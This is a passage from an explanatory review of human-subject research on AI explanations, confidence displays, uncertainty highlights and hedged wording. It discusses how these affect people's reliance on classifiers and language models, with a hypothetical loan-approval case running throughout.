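| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | not applicable | 73.9% | 35.3% |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones (p = 0.003), but not significantly faster than with no highlights (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed weren't significant either. Probability-based highlights gave no detectable benefit on any measure.

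The last row partly reflects which tokens each method picked, because the edit-based method picked tokens that people tend to change anyway. Without highlights, programmers left 53.5% of those tokens unchanged, so highlighting them prompted many extra edits. For the low-probability tokens, the unchanged share was 76.8% without highlights and 73.9% with them, as programmers largely ignored marks that didn't point to a plausible fault.

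These results show how useful a very good highlight could be, not what software can produce for new code, because the researchers had already watched people correct the same three solutions. Even so, programmers rated the edit-based highlights only 3.92 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 2.93 for the others. One complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

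### Deciding what to check in a long text

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a score to predict errors in new text. They collected 7,059 passages from 150 texts written by a small language model and had a second model with web search label each passage as supported or not. They then fitted a logistic regression, the same type of model as the loan model, to predict these labels from signals recorded while the first model was writing. A passage's score is 1 minus its estimated probability of being supported.

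The U-Lens system highlights passages of different lengths, from single words to whole paragraphs, and ranks them by score. It also marks statements that seem to conflict. For each highlight, it explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people each checked one text with U-Lens and another with a plain display, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make only five checks per text.

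Participants finished in 22.3 minutes on average with U-Lens and 28.8 with the plain display. They also checked fewer passages that contained no error, an average of 0.13 out of five instead of 1.75. U-Lens was much less helpful for confirming errors than for finding them. Participants judged the checked passages correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the plain display, which isn't a significant difference. The 72.5% is surprisingly low, because nearly all the passages they checked with U-Lens contained an error, and someone who called every one of them wrong would have been right about 97% of the time.

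Both displays used scores from the same trained model, so the experiment doesn't show that trained scores work better than raw token probabilities. The time saved could have come from the shorter highlights, the ranking or the explanations.

Several participants worried about the text that U-Lens left unmarked. One said there was "no way" they would check an unmarked sentence, and another admitted not reading such text very carefully. *SpanUQ* also warns that readers may assume someone has checked any text without a highlight. The main results of the U-Lens study don't include how many errors people missed in unmarked text, so they can't show whether those missed errors cancelled out some of the benefit of marking.

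### "I'm not sure, but"

Generated text can also signal uncertainty in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight medical questions of the kind that Villavicencio and colleagues later used. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

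| Group | Agreed with the system | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system significantly less often and gave significantly more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. General hedges had smaller effects that weren't significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either measure. The only significant difference between them was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

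The improvement is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. Hedging helped because people had been following a very poor system too readily, and hedged answers made them rely more on other sources. People without an AI system, nearly all of whom searched the internet, still did best.

Random hedges would help users less if the system were more accurate. In the first-person group, people's accuracy was 3.0 percentage points lower on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the system was right, and 8.4 points higher when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, random hedging would improve people's accuracy only if the system was right less than about 74% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, it would lower their accuracy by about two points.

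Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested a related question, whether hedges reflect a model's own confidence, on 13 models. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely its other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence. They then averaged the confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think", and used the averages to predict confidence on new questions. The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 on the same task, depending on the model, and 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. Models mostly ranked phrases in a similar order from task to task, but for many models this was largely because sentences without a hedge consistently had the highest confidence. A reader could therefore learn something from whether a model hedges,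 but much less from which hedge it uses.

Readers treat the phrases differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of several dozen phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance.

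The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that models hedged more often in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. But bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, so the extra hedges didn't make relying on the models safer. The study also reports that people tend to rely on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on answers that sound certain. An unhedged sentence, like an unmarked word, may therefore look more reliable than it is.

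### What a highlight has to predict

A highlight is useful if it predicts that the reader will need to change the marked text. Suppose that 3 of the 30 statements about P are false, and the officer has time to check six. If she picks them at random, she will find 0.6 errors on average. If the display highlights six statements, two of them false, she will find both errors by checking those six. Only 1 of the 24 unmarked statements will then be false, so she has some reason to leave them alone.

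If the highlights only mark places where the wording could have been different, she may again find only 0.6 errors on average. About one in ten unmarked statements will still be false, and she may trust the unmarked statements more than she would without highlights.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training highlights on records of the edits that programmers make in their everyday work. A bank could similarly use officers' corrections to generated reports. But such highlights would mark only the kinds of error that people tend to notice. In the base 7 task, removing the highlighted "0" made the code pass every test, but it still failed on one unusual input, and the highlights did not mark this fault. Three of the nine programmers who saw the edit-based highlights submitted code with the fault. The share was similar with the other displays, but these three took less time, 6.8 minutes on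 average. Programmers who made the same mistake took 7.5 minutes without highlights and 9.1 with probability-based ones.

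## Experiments that compare the formats directly

Experiments that each test one format give a bank little guidance on whether to show similar cases, a counterfactual or a confidence score, because the experiments differ in their tasks, classifiers and participants. A direct comparison keeps these the same and varies only the explanation. Several experiments do this for some of the formats, but none of those described below compares all three.

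### Predicting a classifier before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability with 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant worked with one of five explanations:

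- **LIME** fits a simple weighted formula to the model's outputs around one case and displays the weights.
- **Anchor** gives a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same.
- **Prototype** shows the stored example closest to the case, with the features that made them similar.
- **Decision boundary** shows a counterfactual and the steps that lead to it.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

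The prototype explanations came from a separate classifier, which scores each class by e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the case to that class's nearest prototype. If past case A were the prototype for refusals and past case D the prototype for approvals, P would score 0.78 for refusal and 0.007 for approval. Q is closer to D than to A, so this classifier would approve Q, although both of its scores would be close to zero.

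For the decision-boundary explanation, the software generates variations of the case and picks one that changes the prediction with the fewest edits. It then shows the edits one at a time, starting with the one that changes the model's score least. Suppose the only approved variation of P had an income of 45 and a debt of 12. The display would start at P's score of −1, move to −0.5 when income changed, and reach 0.1 when debt changed too.

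Participants took two kinds of test. In the first, they studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and made their predictions again. In the second, they saw a case and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the output after several details of the case had changed. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

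Hase and Bansal never asked participants to predict the model's decision on a case that had been explained to them, because many explanations reveal the decision. For example, anyone who reads that P would have been approved with an income of 50.1 knows that the model refused P. They found that three earlier studies had not taken this precaution. They also made the model's right and wrong predictions equally common, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answer and assuming that the model was right.

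Before seeing the explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on incomes. The table gives the change in accuracy after the explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. It also gives participants' average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well each explanation showed the model's reasons.

| Explanation | Change on reviews | Change on incomes | Rating on reviews | Rating on incomes |
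|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) | 11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | 1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) | 5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | 3.7 (−6.0 to 13.4) | 1.7 (−8.4 to 11.8) | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (−15.2 to 11.3) | 5.3 (−4.8 to 15.4) | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | 3.8 (−7.3 to 14.9) | 0.3 (−10.0 to 10.6) | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only LIME on the income data had a clear effect. When the researchers grouped the results by test, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points (1.0 to 18.1) on changed cases but not on new ones, where the estimate was −2.6 (−12.2 to 7.0). The decision-boundary method had no detectable effect on either type of case.

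Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the case. In the test on new cases, participants had to remember what they had learned from the examples, and some said this was difficult. But two of the 20 comparisons in the analysis were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Participants also saw every problem twice, and no group had a second attempt without explanations, so practice might account for part of any gain.

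One film review suggests why the decision-boundary method helped so little. Participants had to predict whether replacing several words would turn the model's positive prediction negative. The explanation showed a different set of replacements that did so, but participants couldn't easily tell whether the two sets were alike in ways that affected the prediction.

The ratings predicted these gains poorly. On incomes, the composite explanation had the second-highest rating but the smallest gain. Across individual answers on the changed cases, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 on incomes. These ranges are consistent with a modest relationship, but a bank couldn't use the ratings to find the explanation its officers would learn most from.

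### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four explanation formats with predictions shown without an explanation. The formats were the features most important to the model overall, each feature's contribution to one prediction, nearest neighbours, and counterfactuals. They judged each format by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when a prediction was uncertain, and led them to rely on the model appropriately.

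In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. The model had high confidence on some cases and low confidence on others. A final survey tested what participants had understood about the model.

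On the forest task, many of the formats failed all three criteria. People did better with explanations on the reoffending task, where feature contributions met more of the criteria than the other formats. According to *Are Explanations Helpful?*, counterfactuals didn't seem to improve appropriate reliance even on that task, although researchers often recommend them because people explain their own decisions in a similar way. Nearest neighbours didn't stand out either, but Chen and colleagues later found that examples reduced overreliance and feature contributions didn't.

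A follow-up paper, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, extended the comparison to three experiments and a more complex model. Feature contributions again did best on the familiar task, and many formats again met none of the criteria on the unfamiliar one.

Wang and Yin attribute the difference between the tasks to people's knowledge. This makes sense, because someone with views about why people reoffend can question the weight a model gives to past convictions, while few people have views about where spruce trees grow. But the evidence for a difference in knowledge is that 83% of people in a pilot study said they knew more about reoffending, and people who feel familiar with a subject may not be good at predicting it. The two tasks also differed in other ways. A better test would give the same task to loan officers and to people with no experience of lending.

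### Rules and examples in diabetes advice

Counterfactuals are similar to rules, another explanation format. A rule-based explanation of P's refusal would be that the model refuses applicants with a debt of 15 unless their income is above 50, which gives the officer the boundary directly. An example-based explanation would show C, a past applicant whom the bank approved, and the officer would have to infer the boundary.

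van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared the two styles with advice that had no explanation. Participants used a system that advised people with diabetes on their insulin dose. The researchers expected rules to improve understanding because they state the boundary, and expected examples to be more persuasive because they show that similar advice worked in the past.

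Rules slightly improved understanding. People who saw them were better at identifying which factor had decided the advice, but neither style of explanation helped people predict what the system would advise in a new situation. Both styles made people more likely to follow the advice, even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation.

These results separate knowing which factor decided a case from being able to predict other decisions, which a single test of understanding could easily confuse. An officer who reads P's rule can say that income decided the case because the explanation tells her so, but she may still be unable to predict the decision on someone with a different debt. van der Waa and colleagues suggest that both styles fail to improve decisions because they give details about one decision without the reasoning behind the system's advice.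 That would also explain the results on new cases in Hase and Bansal's experiment, and Röber and colleagues' finding that no format improved people's estimates of the AI's predictions.

The ranking of the two styles can also depend on the task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared proxy tasks, in which people predict an AI's output, with tasks in which they make a decision with its help. Results on the proxy tasks didn't predict results on the decision tasks, and people's opinions of the explanations didn't predict how well they decided. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists a comparison in which people trusted rules more than examples when making decisions, but examples more than rules in proxy tasks. Both styles improved the decisions, with no significant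 difference between them.

### Language models in place of participants

These experiments are expensive, and even one with hundreds of participants may be too small to detect a difference between two similar formats. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether multimodal language models, which read images as well as text, could stand in for the participants. They adapted five published experiments and instructed 14 models to answer as if they were participants. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude 4.8 Opus and several with downloadable weights.

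In four of the five experiments, the researchers compared each model's ranking of the formats with the ranking from the human results. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two neighbouring formats in a ranking of three gives 0.5. The fifth experiment had no matching human ratings, so they tested only whether models were less willing to follow recourse plans that required larger changes, as people had been in an earlier study.

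| Adapted experiment | What the models compared | Average correlation | Models above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film | Six ways to explain a recommendation | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
| Learning a rule | Counterfactual, causal and no explanations | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Predicting incomes | Similar cases, feature contributions and no AI help | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | Three displays of its data and reasoning | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
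| Getting a loan | 200 plans for recourse | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

The second experiment is based on the SafeLimit study of drink-driving by Warren and colleagues, and eight models reproduced the human order exactly. The third is based on the study by Chen and colleagues, and four models reproduced the order exactly.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a model that ranked three formats at random would have a positive correlation half the time. The human order is also partly noise. In the SafeLimit study, the causal group didn't differ significantly from either of the others, and in the small income experiment, people did almost equally well alone and with feature contributions. A language model that swapped these last two conditions would score 0.5 instead of 1, although the human data can't show which order is right.

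The language models most clearly failed as substitutes for people who need advice on Chen and colleagues' other task, identifying professions from biographies. The models did this so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues report this task in an appendix and leave it out of the main results, so the average for reliance covers only the income task.

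Models were also poor at imitating the healthcare professionals who had tried to improve a diabetes classifier by editing its training data. Two of the Claude models had correlations of −0.5. In a sample of 420 responses from all the models, 21% contradicted numbers or rules in the prompt, but these responses were about as likely as the others to improve the classifier.

Across 26 pairs of formats in the four ranking experiments, more models reproduced the human order when the human averages were further apart. Kenny and colleagues take this as a reason to use the method for formats that differ in structure, such as counterfactuals and no explanation. But the models are least reliable on close comparisons, which are the ones a designer needs help with after ruling out the poor formats.

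Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to supplement computed measures, such as the number of features a counterfactual changes, and to choose which formats to test with people, but not to replace user tests. This is sensible because computed measures often have little to do with people's reactions. The researchers suggest starting with about 100 simulated responses, which recovered 93% of the comparisons in a model's own full results. That figure shows how stable the model's answers are, but a model can consistently mispredict people's reactions.

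### The effort of checking

An explanation may fail because reading it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats people as weighing the effort and benefits of working on the task against those of accepting the AI's answer. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how difficult the maze was, how difficult the explanation was, and how much money participants could earn. The last study measured how much people valued different explanations by having them trade effort against payment.

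The loan officer faces the same choice. Suppose a wrong refusal leads to a complaint that takes her 40 minutes, and a full check of an application takes 20 minutes and always reveals any mistake. If the classifier is well calibrated, P's refusal has a 27% chance of being wrong, so a check saves her 0.27 × 40 = 10.8 minutes on average. This is less than the 20 minutes the check takes, so she accepts the refusal. If an explanation cut the check to five minutes, checking would be worthwhile.

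By this reasoning, a format reduces overreliance if it makes mistakes easier to find. Labelled photographs of leaves did this in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, because participants could compare the leaves by eye. With P's counterfactual, the officer would still need the full 20 minutes, because an income of 50.1 has no bearing on whether P would repay the loan at an income of 40.

Displayed confidence changes how much time a check can be expected to save, whereas an explanation can change how long the check takes. If the classifier's confidence in a refusal were 0.55 instead of 0.73, a check would save 18 minutes on average. A user would then check the refusal if that took 15 minutes, but would still accept it without checking if it took 20. Confidence and an explanation that is easy to check could therefore be more useful together than either is alone.

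The maze studies support this account under favourable conditions, because anyone can verify a route through a maze by following it. An officer can't know for certain whether P would repay, however much effort they make. The account also doesn't explain every failure of explanations. The participants who read about insulin doses may have been willing to check the advice, but the explanation contained nothing they could check it against.

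### Deciding before the advice appears

A designer can also make people think about the case before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs in an experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. In one design, participants made a decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their decision. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they asked.

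These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but people disliked them and gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. A bank that chose its display based on its officers' preferences would probably reject the design that helped them catch the most errors.

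Wang and Yin had participants decide before seeing the classifier's decision, as did Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in their experiment on displayed confidence. This is one of the designs that reduce overreliance, so an officer who sees "refuse" at the top of an application before reading it may defer to the classifier more than those participants did.

Asking officers to decide first could also make them rely too little on the classifier, which would be costly if it is much better than they are at predicting who will repay.

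### Explanations and confidence across 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. For each experiment, they compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination was worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people made decisions, while combinations did better on tasks where people created something, such as a text.

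Neither an explanation nor a displayed confidence made a significant difference to this result. Whether people or the AI did better at the task alone mattered more. People and the AI together tended to beat either alone when people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the invented example of two loan officers, in which the classifier's confidence helped only the officer who knew something the classifier didn't.

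Explanations and confidence may still sometimes help, despite this finding. A person assisted by a classifier can do worse than the better of the two alone but still decide better than they would unaided, which may be all a bank needs if the law requires a person to decide. The analysis also compares experiments that displayed explanations or confidence with others that didn't, and these differed in their tasks and participants as well. It groups all explanations together, so the average could hide the benefit of a format that helped people catch errors if other formats led them to accept wrong advice.
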